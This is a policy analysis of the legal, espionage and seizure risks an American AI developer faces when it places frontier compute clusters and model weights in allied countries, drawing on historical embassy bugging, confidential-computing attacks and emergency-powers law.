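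Britain could order an American cloud company to help copy a set of weights and keep the copying secret, while US export rules forbid the transfer or a US court orders the company to disclose it. The company could not obey both governments. American courts do not automatically excuse a company from an order because foreign law forbids compliance. They weigh the interests of the two states, and the company may still face penalties.

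In practice, much depends on which government can do more harm to the company and its staff. The host can seek an injunction against the local subsidiary and punish its staff, while the United States can fine the parent company or cut off its supply of chips. Richardson and colleagues observe that a legal claim over a data centre gives a government real control only if it can enforce the claim, the company cooperates, or the governments reach an agreement.

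Their dataset of 775 foreign projects gives a rough idea of how common such overlaps could be. In 2024 the researchers used an AI search tool to ask about "sovereign compute projects" in each of 193 countries, checked the results by hand and recorded who operated each project. They found projects in 123 countries, with existing and planned investment of $360 billion. US companies operated only 18 per cent of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48 per cent of the investment. Among projects with a reported AI use, the US share of investment was 56 per cent.

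The 48 per cent figure is probably too low for the sample, because 36 per cent of the investment had no identified operator and the figure counts none of that as American. Among investment with a known operator, the US share was 75 per cent. The true share could be anywhere from 48 to 84 per cent, depending on who runs the rest. The data also ends in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf agreements, and includes many ordinary government data centres that no one would use to train a frontier model.

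Richardson and colleagues then add the computing capacity on American soil, which they put at 54 per cent of the world total. If US companies operate 48 per cent of the remainder, the United States has a possible legal claim over

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76,

or about 76 per cent of global capacity. The calculation assumes that money invested is a good guide to computing power and that the sample represents the world. It also measures where Washington could assert authority, which is much more than what it could control against a host's wishes.

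The operator's nationality affects how likely it is to resist an order. An American cloud company could lose customers and must answer to its home government, so it has good reason to fight, as Apple did. A local operator with close ties to the state has far less reason to resist. If the same secrecy rule applied, the developer and the US government might never learn of the order.

### Whether allied courts and treaties would prevent abuse

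Supporters of allied hosting can reply, with good evidence, that every country, including the United States, has legal powers of this kind, and that democracies limit them with safeguards. In Britain, a senior judge as well as a minister must approve warrants for the intelligence services. Canada's government strengthened the safeguards in its bill after criticism of an earlier version, which would have let the minister issue orders without the Intelligence Commissioner's approval. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Sweden's cable law violated the right to privacy, partly because it lacked adequate rules for sharing intelligence with foreign partners.

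The Apple judgment also shows that judges will test a government's claims about national security. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) praises the Tribunal for examining the evidence instead of taking the Home Secretary's word. The government said it had consistently refused to confirm or deny that the notice existed, although newspapers had attributed the story to officials. It also produced no assessment showing that earlier disclosures had done harm.

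These safeguards mostly protect people from excesses by their own state rather than protecting an ally's technological lead. A British minister considering a notice must consider its benefits, the number of users, the cost, the feasibility and any other effect on the company. Canada's bill has a similar list that adds privacy and cybersecurity. Neither list includes harm to an ally, though both are open-ended enough for a sympathetic minister to consider it. A Judicial Commissioner asks whether the minister could reasonably find the notice necessary and proportionate for Britain's purposes, so an order that benefits Britain but harms the United States could pass.

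Courts can also be too slow. At least two years will have passed between Apple's first notice and a full hearing on whether the government acted lawfully. A late ruling against an order to build an access tool is still useful, because the company can remove the tool. But if the order was to hand over weights, the host might already have copied the model, used it and moved on to a newer one. The Canadian rule that suspends a CSIS production order during a challenge is much better suited to this problem.

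Treaties add little protection. An agreement that Britain and the United States signed in 2019 lets each country's investigators request data directly from the other's companies. It forbids Britain to use this channel to target Americans, but it leaves in place Britain's domestic powers over companies on its territory. Diplomatic pressure may be a stronger restraint. The United States seems to have won a concession on Americans' data in 2025, and it would presumably push much harder to protect the weights of a frontier model. But it can object only if someone tells it about the order, and under British law the operator needs the minister's permission to disclose it.

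There is no public evidence that Britain, Canada or a Nordic government has used these laws to take a foreign company's trade secrets. Doing so would put their relations with the United States at risk, so they are much more likely to order an operator to create access for police or intelligence work, which could unintentionally expose the weights to other spies. But the lack of known abuses is less reassuring because such orders are not made public. The Apple notice became known because someone told the *Washington Post*.

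## Physical access by the host's intelligence services

A legal order alerts at least one person at the operator. An intelligence service can avoid alerting anyone there by getting its own people or devices into the building, and a warrant may make the intrusion lawful in the host country.

Spies can attack a cluster over the internet from anywhere in the world, so the extra risk of hosting it abroad depends on what they gain by being close to the machines. A hacker has to move stolen model weights out through the network, where the developer can slow the transfer. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), written for sites meant to withstand the most capable states, proposes a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If the limit were one megabyte a second, two terabytes of weights would take 23 days to copy, whereas a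 person in the building could carry them out on a portable drive.

Someone with physical access to the hardware can also measure its power use and radio emissions, read signals as they pass between components, or fit an altered part that stays in place when the developer reinstalls the software. A small intelligence service that lacks the skill to hack a leading AI company might still manage to bribe a technician or replace a circuit board.

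### The embassy in Moscow

The best-documented case of a host government compromising a building during construction is the US embassy in Moscow. A 1972 agreement let the Soviet side make concrete sections off-site, and Soviet labourers began building in 1979. American inspectors eventually found listening devices throughout the structure. The United States stopped work in August 1985, when the office building was 65 per cent complete.

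The Soviet Union was far more careful with the embassy it was building in Washington at the same time. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987) compares the two projects. In Washington, about 30 Soviet supervisors watched 100 American workers and allowed only concrete poured on site. In Moscow, 20 to 30 US Navy engineers watched 600 to 800 Soviet labourers, and no American supervised the making of the concrete sections. American blueprints labelled the offices by name, so the KGB knew which rooms were sensitive. "Mishaps" soon disabled the American security cameras.

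The committee also found that American officials would not put security ahead of construction speed. Companies planning clusters abroad would be tempted to do the same, since their main reason for building there is speed.

Repairing the damage took much longer. The committee recommended demolition because nobody could be sure of finding every device. In 1991 the head of the KGB gave the American ambassador the plans of the bugging system. *Cleaning the Bug House* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2012) reports that the ambassador replied that people would think the KGB head had left out a quarter of the bugs. The United States finally removed the top floors and had American contractors with top-secret clearance build new ones, using materials that armed guards escorted from Finland. The embassy opened in 2000, at a cost of more than $370 million.

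The typewriters in the old embassy are a closer parallel to AI chips. *Learning from the Enemy*, a history published by the US National Security Agency (NSA) (Maneki, 2012), describes how Soviet intelligence hid devices in sixteen typewriters at the embassy and the Leningrad consulate. Each device sensed which characters a typist struck and transmitted them by radio. Soviet agents probably installed the devices while customs officials had the typewriters. The Americans missed them for about eight years, and searched thoroughly only after a friendly government found a bug in its own embassy and warned them. Encrypting the embassy's messages did not protect them, because the devices captured the text as it was typed. An AI chip has a similar weakness if it processes the model's weights unencrypted.

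An ally such as Canada or Norway has much less reason to bug an American facility than the Soviet Union had, and much more to lose if the United States finds out. It could also agree to terms that Moscow would have refused, such as American builders and unannounced inspections. But a commercial data centre has less legal protection than an embassy, which the host's officials may not enter without permission. Democracies also bug buildings. Kessler (1987) reported in *The Secrets of Mount Alto* that the Soviets found bugs in materials delivered to their Washington site, including a toilet partition. Allies spy on each other too. Documents leaked in 2013 indicated that the United States had targeted the phone of Germany's chancellor, Angela Merkel.

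### From delivery to disposal

After construction, the host's intelligence services could next gain access to the equipment during delivery. Chips arriving in a foreign country pass through customs, where officials can lawfully open the crates. In 1984 the NSA replaced the electronics in the US embassy in Moscow with about ten tons of new equipment. It sent the equipment as diplomatic cargo, which Soviet customs could not inspect. It also sealed the machines in plastic bags that could not be copied in the Soviet Union, marked the staples microscopically and put light sensors in the trailers to record when anyone opened the doors.

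A large cluster has too many parts to inspect each one thoroughly. Thiergart and colleagues suggest testing a sample of the chips before accepting them, which can reveal a fault that affects a whole batch but is likely to miss a few altered chips. If an intelligence service tampered with ten chips out of 100,000 and the developer tested 1,000 at random, the developer would have about a 10 per cent chance of testing at least one of the ten.

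Staff are a risk throughout the life of the site. The Moscow embassy once employed over 200 Soviet citizens in support jobs, which gave the KGB opportunities to spy. But the most damaging insider was an American Marine guard, Clayton Lonetree, who admitted in December 1986 that he had helped the KGB obtain classified material. To avoid relying on trust in individuals, the draft standard would allow only people with the company's highest clearance to enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and would require two of them to be present at all times.

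Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting is "inherently limited" and that companies may need a government's help. At a site abroad, much of that help would have to come from the host, whose agencies hold the police and financial records of local applicants. The host's help is useful against Chinese recruitment but does not protect against the host's own intelligence service, which could help choose the staff.

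Power and cooling contractors have good reasons to visit and often attract less scrutiny than the people who run the computers. At the US embassy in Moscow, almost half the employees of the American company responsible for electrical and mechanical systems lacked the required clearances, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Crisis of Security at State*. The electricity supply can also leak information, because a chip's power use varies with its calculations. The draft standard calls for equipment that smooths the supply, and for shielding around the racks that cuts radio emissions by 100 decibels, or ten-billionfold. Without these protections, an eavesdropper could plausibly learn something about a model's design or recover an encryption key, though collecting a trillion weights this way would be much harder.

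The host can easily tap the network cables outside the fence. Encryption should make the intercepted traffic useless, and the draft standard calls for two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, in case one has a hidden flaw. It leaves open whether a long-distance link would be safe from the most capable states. If not, the developer would have to send large files such as weights by courier, on encrypted drives. That would seriously inconvenience researchers in California who use a cluster in Norway every day.

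Parts fail frequently at this scale, so the cluster needs maintenance for as long as it runs, and every repair is a chance to bring in an altered component or take a drive away. The draft standard would require cleared staff to escort visiting technicians and log everything they do. Disposal is easier to secure. Old drives may contain earlier versions of the model, but if the developer has always encrypted the drives, it can destroy the keys, and staff can shred the drives before they leave the site.

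### Keeping the weights encrypted

The main technical defence is to make sure that whoever has the machines cannot read what is on them. Encrypting stored files does not protect the weights during training. Confidential computing fills this gap with chip features that keep data encrypted or isolated during processing. Combined with control over the keys, it works roughly as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights before sending them abroad and keeps the key on a server in the United States.
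2. When a machine in the cluster starts, its processors record a digital fingerprint of the software they have loaded. They sign it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the hardware. This signed proof is called attestation.
3. The developer's server checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches approved software.
4. If both checks succeed, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected part of that machine can open.
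5. The machine decrypts the weights inside the protected area. It encrypts every saved copy before the file leaves that area.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes this protection on Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips (GPUs). The system shields the weights on the main processor, in the AI chip's memory, and on the links between chips. The operator's software, which normally has complete control of a machine, cannot read them.

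This protects much better against hackers, dishonest administrators and people who steal a drive. It also blocks some easier physical attacks. Earlier researchers had shown that an eavesdropper on the connections inside a computer could reconstruct a model, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) notes that encrypting those connections makes this harder. The developer can also refuse to send keys to a machine it no longer trusts, though that does not remove a key already in use.

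### When the attacker holds the machine

Research published in 2025 showed that someone with physical access can defeat these protections. In October, a team led by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced TEE.fail, an attack on trusted execution environments (TEEs), the protected areas of processors. They attached inexpensive hardware to a server's memory and extracted secrets from Intel's and AMD's latest TEEs. Battering RAM, another attack disclosed that year, exploited a similar weakness.

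Nvidia's system is affected because it relies on the protected area of an Intel or AMD processor. The researchers told SecurityWeek that their attack "also breaks GPU attestation". In principle, a machine under an attacker's control could give the developer's server a false proof of its state. The server would then release the key, which the attacker could use to decrypt the weights.

The underlying problem is that the same data, stored at the same place in memory, looks identical each time the processor encrypts it, so an observer can learn from the repetitions. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that an older Intel system for consumer computers avoided this by varying the encryption with every write to memory. Chip makers gave up that protection to cover far larger amounts of memory, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field. Restoring it would require changing the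 processor's hardware, so an update to existing machines cannot fully fix the problem.

AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no countermeasures because physical attacks are "out of scope" for its product. Intel repeated its earlier statement to the same effect in *TEE.fail* (2025). When the research came out, The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory. It also reported that the researchers recommended software countermeasures, which were likely to be expensive.

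The makers' position is reasonable for most customers, because an attacker has to install a device on the machine, which is hard in a well-guarded data centre, as *TEE Anchor* also observes. Confidential computing therefore depends on the guards. With an American operator in Canada, the guards work for a company that wants to keep the host's spies out. If a local company close to the government runs the site, the guards may let the spies in, and the chips then offer much less protection.

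More secure hardware is possible. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes special protection for model weights where existing protected areas are insufficient. The SL5 draft calls for AI chips that resist physical tampering and isolate their own memory without relying on another processor. Such features take years to develop and must be designed in before manufacture, so companies ordering chips for clusters that open in 2027 should not count on having them.

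### How secure the laboratories are now

The usual scale for comparing AI companies' security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the research institute RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. They identified 38 ways to attack a model's weights, including physical ones, and defined five security levels by the attackers each should probably stop:

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
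|---|---|
| **SL1** | Amateurs |
| **SL2** | Professional hackers looking for an easy target |
| **SL3** | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| **SL4** | Standard operations by the most capable states |
| **SL5** | The top-priority operations of those states |

The gap between the last two levels is large. Thiergart and colleagues compare a top-priority operation to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and the support of a state's infrastructure. AI companies approaching AGI should expect to become targets of such operations.

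Leading companies are a long way from SL5. Security reviews reported by the *Financial Times* on 4 December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). These ratings suggest little progress since May 2025, when Thiergart (2025, *Security*) estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. The comparison is loose because the 2025 figure was a personal estimate.

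Anthropic's own security standard supports the lower end of the scale, since it aims to stop most attackers but excludes state programmes that specifically target the company (quoted by AI Lab Watch). Recent incidents required much less than a state's resources. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through a contractor's access. In July, the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts, according to *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026).

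### The ally's spies and China's

An allied host's intelligence service would have the best access to the cluster. It could place an officer among the technicians, use the power company to arrange a visit, or ask the police to keep other people away. Britain's service is also among the most skilled in the world.

It is less clear what an ally would gain from stealing a model. A model with a trillion parameters would fit in the memory of about 25 Nvidia H100 chips, so an intelligence service could secretly run a single copy for hacking or analysis. Building a national AGI programme around it would take far more chips, and hiding the model's origin would be difficult. A government that could buy access to American models would have little reason to risk losing American intelligence and protection for a stolen one. This could change if the United States kept its best models to itself. An ally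 might then spy to find out how close the developer was to AGI.

China has a stronger motive. Its companies already copy American models by distillation (training a model on another model's answers). The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) found that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) since at least late 2024, probably with their government's knowledge. They used ordinary user access, so the location of the chips made no difference. But distillation can only imitate models that outsiders can already use. To get the weights of an unreleased model, China would need to hack the developer or gain access to the cluster.

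A Chinese intelligence service working in an allied country would look for the weakest part of the host's security, such as a subcontractor whose staff the host had barely vetted or a power company with poorly protected computers. It could also attempt sabotage, which would benefit a rival far more than an ally, who has little to gain from it. Thiergart warns that if two countries were close to automating AI research, even a gradual, hidden loss of performance could put one of them far behind.

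In Canada, Britain and the Nordic countries, China therefore looks like a greater threat than the host's own intelligence service, which is more likely to help counter China than to assist it. The Gulf monarchies are harder to judge. Their services could enter a site with few legal obstacles, and their governments have close relations with both China and the United States. An American developer there would have to worry that the host might pass what it found to China.

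### Compared with a site in the United States

Building the clusters in the United States would not remove most of these threats, because American clusters also contain parts from foreign suppliers and their developers employ many foreign researchers. Nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China by some measures, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), and government background checks can take years. Thiergart cites a Google engineer who took over 500 documents on chip design.

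Research methods already leak in the United States, as Aschenbrenner complained, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation or a visible screen can reveal one. If the researchers stay in California, moving the cluster abroad may add little to this risk. But the move does expose the weights to the host country, because they have to be wherever the cluster is.

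How much a foreign site adds to the risk of losing the weights depends on how well the developer has protected everything else. Suppose that a state has a 30 per cent chance of stealing them by hacking, and that building abroad adds a separate 5 per cent chance of theft through the site. The total chance is

1 − (0.70 × 0.95) = 33.5 per cent,

only slightly worse than before. Now suppose the developer improves its defences and cuts the chance of a successful hack to 2 per cent. The same foreign site then raises the total from 2 per cent to 6.9 per cent, more than tripling it. These figures are invented, but they explain why the location of a cluster can seem unimportant while laboratories are at SL3 and become a serious problem as they approach SL5.

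A suspected theft would also be harder to investigate abroad. In the United States, the FBI can search the site, question the staff and watch a suspect for months. Abroad it needs the host's permission, and asking would alert the host's service if the host were the suspect. In 1984 the NSA got around a similar problem in Moscow by telling embassy employees that they were getting an equipment upgrade, then flying the old machines home to X-ray them. An American operator could similarly make a routine of sending randomly selected chips and circuit boards home for inspection, provided that its agreement with the host allowed the shipments to leave unopened.

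## Seizure, requisition and cutting off a cluster in a crisis

Secret orders and spying leave the cluster running for its owner. In a crisis a host government could instead act openly and take away some or all of the owner's control. It has five main ways to do so, listed here from the mildest in law to the most drastic:

| Act | What the host gains | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Cutting power or network links** | Pressure on the owner and its government, but no computing | Working time, until the supply returns |
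| **Barring chips from leaving** | Time to decide, with the chips still within reach | The ability to move the chips elsewhere |
| **Imposing new management** | A working site with its staff and contracts | Control, though it remains the owner and may have to pay the bills |
| **Requisitioning the machines' use** | Computing for as long as the emergency lasts | The same computing, usually for some payment |
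| **Taking ownership** | Chips and buildings to keep or sell | The whole site, for whatever compensation it can obtain |

Cutting a cluster's power is legally milder than seizing or requisitioning it, but it can do more immediate damage. A power cut stops all work at once, while a cluster under new management might keep serving its customers.

### From a power cut to nationalisation

A host can cut the electricity without entering the site, and can claim that a grid shortage forced it to. On-site gas turbines help only if the host lets gas reach them. The 100-megawatt site in the Carnegie model would earn nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so a one-gigawatt site might lose around $2 billion in revenue for each month without power. If the host cuts the network links instead, the machines keep running, but researchers abroad can no longer direct them. If the developer keeps its decryption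 keys on a server in the United States, any machine that restarts cannot decrypt the weights until the link returns.

A Canadian province has already used electricity exports as leverage in a trade dispute. In March 2025 Ontario put a 25 per cent surcharge on power exported to Minnesota, Michigan and New York, and its premier, Doug Ford, threatened to cut off the supply completely. Ontario suspended the surcharge a day later, after President Trump threatened to double tariffs on Canadian steel and aluminium, and nobody lost power. Provincial governments also own most of the hydroelectric companies that would supply a Canadian cluster, and a promise from Ottawa might not bind them.

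A ban on removing the chips does the host very little harm, because the cluster keeps working. Under the ban, the owner can no longer threaten to leave, and the host can still requisition the machines later. Sweden has a legal tool for such a ban. Its Requisition Act, as amended in Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i förfogandelagen (1978:262)* (2019), lets any authority that may requisition property also forbid its owner to dispose of it.

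Replacing the management of the cloud company that runs a cluster probably gives the host government the most control for the least effort, because the staff, supplier contracts and passwords stay in place. But the new managers get only the access the company already had, so they cannot decrypt the model weights if only the developer holds the keys.

Requisitioning the use of a cluster resembles a forced rental, while taking ownership of it resembles a forced sale. Owning the chips would not in itself give the host government a right to the developer's software or trade secrets, but a government willing to take a cluster could also pass a law to claim those.

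### Emergency powers in five countries

| | Trigger | What the government may do | Parliament's role | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United Kingdom** | Threat of serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or to security from war or terrorism | Requisition, confiscate or destroy property | Regulations lapse seven days after ministers present them unless both Houses approve | Optional under the statute, but human rights law protects property |
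| **Canada** | Four kinds of national emergency, including coercion by another country, and war | Appropriate, control, use or dispose of property | Either House can end the emergency | "Reasonable", and the government may set a maximum |
| **Norway** | War, a threat of war, or danger to the country's independence or security | Issue decrees with the force of law, and requisition property under separate acts | The government must inform parliament, which can repeal the decrees | Full, under the constitution |
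| **Sweden** | War or, if the government so decides, danger of war or extraordinary conditions caused by war | Take ownership or use of property, and demand services | Must approve the use of the powers when Sweden is not at war | Set by valuation rules in the act |
| **Finland** | Armed attack or a serious threat of one, or a grave threat to the economy or to vital services | Control supplies, including electricity, and demand property in a state of defence | Decides whether emergency decrees stay in force | Full for expropriation, under the constitution |

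Legislators designed these powers for wars, shortages and disasters. Britain's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* defines a threat to human welfare through a closed list: death, illness, homelessness, damage to property, and disruption of supplies, communications, transport or health services. Falling behind in AI is not an emergency under the Act, but a severe electricity shortage would be, as would a war abroad that threatened serious damage to British security. Ministers must also consider each measure urgent and proportionate. Emergency regulations last 30 days at most, which is long enough to copy everything on a cluster. Ministers can then make new ones, and anything done under the old ones remains valid.

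Canada's law is easier to apply to a quarrel over AI. The *Emergencies Act* (1988) defines an international emergency as one that involves Canada and at least one other country and arises from "acts of intimidation or coercion" or serious force. On a literal reading, American economic pressure could count, though the situation would have to endanger Canadians' lives or the country's sovereignty, and no other law could be able to deal with it. The government could then control an industry's equipment and facilities for 60 days at a time. It could also direct people to provide essential services they are competent to provide, for reasonable pay, which would help it keep a cluster's technicians at work. A war emergency lasts up to 120 days and allows almost any order the government thinks advisable. It can arise from an imminent war that involves only Canada's allies, so a war between the United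 States and China could be enough.

Canadian courts review such decisions, but slowly. The government used the Emergencies Act against protesters in Ottawa in February 2022 and ended the emergency after nine days. The Federal Court ruled in January 2024 that the government had lacked legal justification, and an appeal court later agreed. In October 2026 the government was still objecting to "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight" (CP24, *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court*, 2026). That month the Supreme Court agreed to hear its appeal (Global News, *Supreme Court to hear federal appeal over use of Emergencies Act*, 2026). The owner of a seized cluster could win its case long after the chips had become obsolete.

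The Swedish and Norwegian emergency laws date from the Cold War and depend more closely on war or the danger of it. In Sweden, a requisition must normally name a particular owner, though in war or a comparable crisis the government can take a whole class of property from everyone who holds it. If the property is not for the armed forces, an ordinance in Svensk författningssamling (2019), the country's official statute book, would have the county board decide on a data centre's land and buildings and another authority, chosen by the government, decide on the chips. In peacetime, Norway's cabinet can also use the Security Act of 2018 to stop an activity that puts national security interests at risk. It did so in 2021 to block the sale of an engine maker, Bergen Engines, to a Russian-controlled company. Finland has been rewriting its Emergency Powers Act of 2011 since 2022.

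### What friendly governments have done

The gaps in these statutes give limited protection, because a parliament can fill them quickly. On Saturday 12 April 2025, Britain recalled its parliament to stop the Chinese company Jingye from closing British Steel's blast furnaces, and the resulting bill was law by the evening. Hansard's *House of Commons* (2025) shows that ministers presented the bill that morning and scheduled the main debate for the same day.

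The *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* lets a minister give orders to a steel company whose plant is at risk of closing. If the company disobeys or might disobey, the minister can enter its premises by force and do anything its managers could do. The government can charge the costs to the company or its parent group, and compensation is at the minister's discretion. According to the Act's official notes, the orders can include cancelling contracts of any kind. A similar law for data centres would let ministers order an operator to end the developer's lease.

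The government nationalised British Steel on 16 July 2026, fifteen months after taking control of it and the day after a second act became law. A minister apologised to the Commons because the regulations had taken effect before Parliament saw them, and said the government had wanted the transfer to happen "outside of working hours" (Westminster Brief's *British Steel* (2026)). An independent valuer will decide how much compensation Jingye should receive, and the minister said the amount "could be nil".

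This case involved a Chinese owner that wanted to shut a loss-making factory, but an American company could end up in a similar position. If Washington told a developer to withdraw from Britain during a dispute, ministers would again face a foreign owner about to close a site they considered essential.

The Dutch intervention at Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen, is a better guide to what happens afterwards. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which no government had used before, to block or reverse company decisions for up to a year. He feared that Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, was moving technology and production out of Europe. In early October an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive and put almost all of Wingtech's shares under an administrator, so Wingtech lost control of the company while still owning it.

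China retaliated within days by barring exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged most of its chips. Carmakers in several countries soon ran short. The minister suspended his order on 19 November, after China had begun to let shipments through, but the court's measures remained, and the two halves of the company have been fighting ever since:

- By the start of September 2026, a Chinese court had frozen about 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related company, along with Nexperia's stakes in several Chinese subsidiaries, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026), an article in a state-run newspaper.
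- In November, Nexperia sued Wingtech and others for $2 billion, alleging that they had built a competing supply chain in China (Li (2026), in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*).
- On 11 November, the Amsterdam court imposed new restrictions on Wingtech, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026)).
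- The officials whom the court put in charge then began looking for investors to take a minority or majority stake, as Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reported.

Wingtech's shares had by then lost more than 70 per cent of their value in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). The dispute has badly hurt both sides. The Dutch government took control of a company whose supply chain ran through the owner's country, and a host that seized an AI cluster would have the same problem because it would depend on American chips.

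China is a rival of both Britain and the Netherlands, so neither case shows that an ally would treat an American company this way. In two older cases, the governments were on good terms. In August 1914, days before entering the First World War, Britain seized two battleships that its shipyards had built for the Ottoman Empire, which was neutral and had a British admiral advising its navy. Britain gained two modern battleships and kept them from a possible enemy. Germany promptly gave the Ottomans two warships of its own, and by November the empire was at war with Britain. The seizure angered the Ottoman public, which had helped pay for the ships through public collections, but it probably did not decide the empire's entry into the war, since the government had already signed a secret alliance with Germany. In the peace treaty of 1923, Turkey gave up its claim to the money paid for the ships.

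The United States did something similar to Norway, a friendly neutral country. In August 1917, four months after joining the war, it requisitioned all large ships under construction in American yards, including many that Norwegians had ordered. In October 1922, an arbitration tribunal in The Hague ruled that the United States had taken the Norwegians' contracts and owed them nearly $12 million. The United States paid but objected to the tribunal's reasoning. The shipowners were treated much better than the Ottomans, but they waited five years for compensation and never got their ships, which they had needed most in 1917, when freight rates were very high.

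In both wartime cases, a government took a friendly country's property because it was already on the government's own territory and suddenly had great military value. The same could be true of a US AI cluster in an allied country during a race to AGI.

### What a seized cluster is worth

A host that seized an AI cluster would depend more on the former owner than one that seized a battleship, which needs only a crew and ammunition. But the chips are general-purpose, so a host that could not decrypt the developer's weights could erase the drives, install standard software and run a freely available model or one of its own. Encryption therefore protects the developer's secrets, but the host could still use most of the computing power unless the owner can disable the chips remotely.

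The host would also need people to run the cluster. Local technicians could keep the power and cooling running, and emergency law might oblige them to stay. But most of the engineers who know how to train a frontier model on tens of thousands of chips work for the developer in another country. A host with few such specialists might use the cluster only for inference, which is easier to run than a large training job.

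Hardware faults would then begin to shrink the cluster. Meta reported in 2024 that 419 unexpected faults interrupted the training of Llama 3 over 54 days on about 16,000 Nvidia chips. The chips or their memory caused roughly half of these, which is equivalent to about 9 per cent of the chips developing a fault in a year. Many would work again after a repair, but a host cut off from American suppliers would have to strip some machines for parts to fix others.

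The growth of rival clusters would reduce its relative value much faster. Between mid-2024 and March 2026, the power drawn by the largest data centres grew roughly 3.7-fold a year. If that pace continued and the host could not replace the 9 per cent of chips that failed each year, a seized cluster that had equalled the largest in the world would shrink in relative terms to

0.91 / 3.7 ≈ 0.25,

or a quarter of the leader's size, after one year, and to about 6 per cent after two. The true decline would probably be steeper, since newer chips do more work per megawatt. Any weights the host managed to read would also age as developers released better models. A government that seized a cluster would have to benefit from it within months.

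### The host's calculation

A rational host would take the cluster only if it expected to gain more than it lost:

*C* + *W* + *B* > *K* + *S* + *T* + *P*

The left side contains the value of the computing (*C*), the weights the host can read (*W*) and the cluster as a bargaining chip (*B*). The right side contains the compensation the host pays (*K*) and what it loses in future chips and technical support (*S*), trade (*T*) and American protection (*P*). The following numbers, for a one-gigawatt cluster in an allied country, are invented for illustration.

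| | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Computing, mostly in the first year | 20 |
| Weights: a 10 per cent chance of reading a model worth $10 billion | 1 |
| Bargaining | 5 |
| **Total gain** | **26** |
| Compensation | 20 |
| Lost chips and support | 30 |
| Lost trade | 50 |
| Lost protection | 100 |
| **Total loss** | **200** |

With values close to these, a host that seized the cluster would lose far more than it gained, even if it paid no compensation and the computing were worth three times as much. This is the best argument for trusting an ally in ordinary times, and it does not depend on the ally's goodwill.

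Aschenbrenner's fear was about a different situation, in which governments believe that whoever builds AGI first will gain a lasting advantage over everyone else. Let *V* be what it is worth to the host to share in that advantage, and *p* the amount by which seizing the cluster raises its chance of doing so. The gain then increases by *pV*, and the host should seize the cluster if

*p* > (200 − 26) / *V*.

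If *V* is $10 trillion, the threshold is 1.74 per cent. A government that expected otherwise to be permanently dominated might set *V* much higher, and then a very small chance would be enough.

The threshold also depends on how much the host trusts the United States. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries, including Britain, Norway, Sweden and Finland, because they opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland. He withdrew the threat within days. If such episodes led a host to value American protection at $20 billion instead of $100 billion, the threshold would fall to 0.94 per cent. But the United States would presumably punish a seizure much more harshly if it believed AGI was at stake. If that tripled the total loss to $600 billion, the threshold would rise to 5.74 per cent.

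Whether a seizure could raise the host's chances by even 2 per cent depends mostly on whether the host gets weights it can read. Without them, a small country would have a shrinking cluster, few experts and a rival with many other sites, so *p* might be close to zero. With the readable weights of a nearly finished AGI, it could skip most of the work and start using the system at once. Keeping the weights unreadable on site therefore protects against seizure as well as theft, because it removes a desperate government's main reason to seize the cluster.

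Withholding keys and experts does not protect a cluster against a power cut, which requires neither. A host that supplied a large share of a developer's computing power in the last months before AGI could threaten to turn it off unless the United States promised to share the result. Making this threat would harm the host far less than seizing the cluster, and the threat would be easy to withdraw. In a race between democracies and their rivals, an ally is more likely to use its position this way than through seizure.

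### Whether compensation and treaties are enough

Some lawyers think investors can manage much of this risk with investment treaties, which let a foreign company bring a claim against the host government before an international tribunal. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that handles such cases, makes this argument for data centres in *AI Data Center Buildout*. Most treaties forbid expropriation without prompt and adequate compensation. They can also cover indirect measures, such as cancelling permits, that destroy an investment's value. Investors who win can enforce some awards in the courts of many countries.

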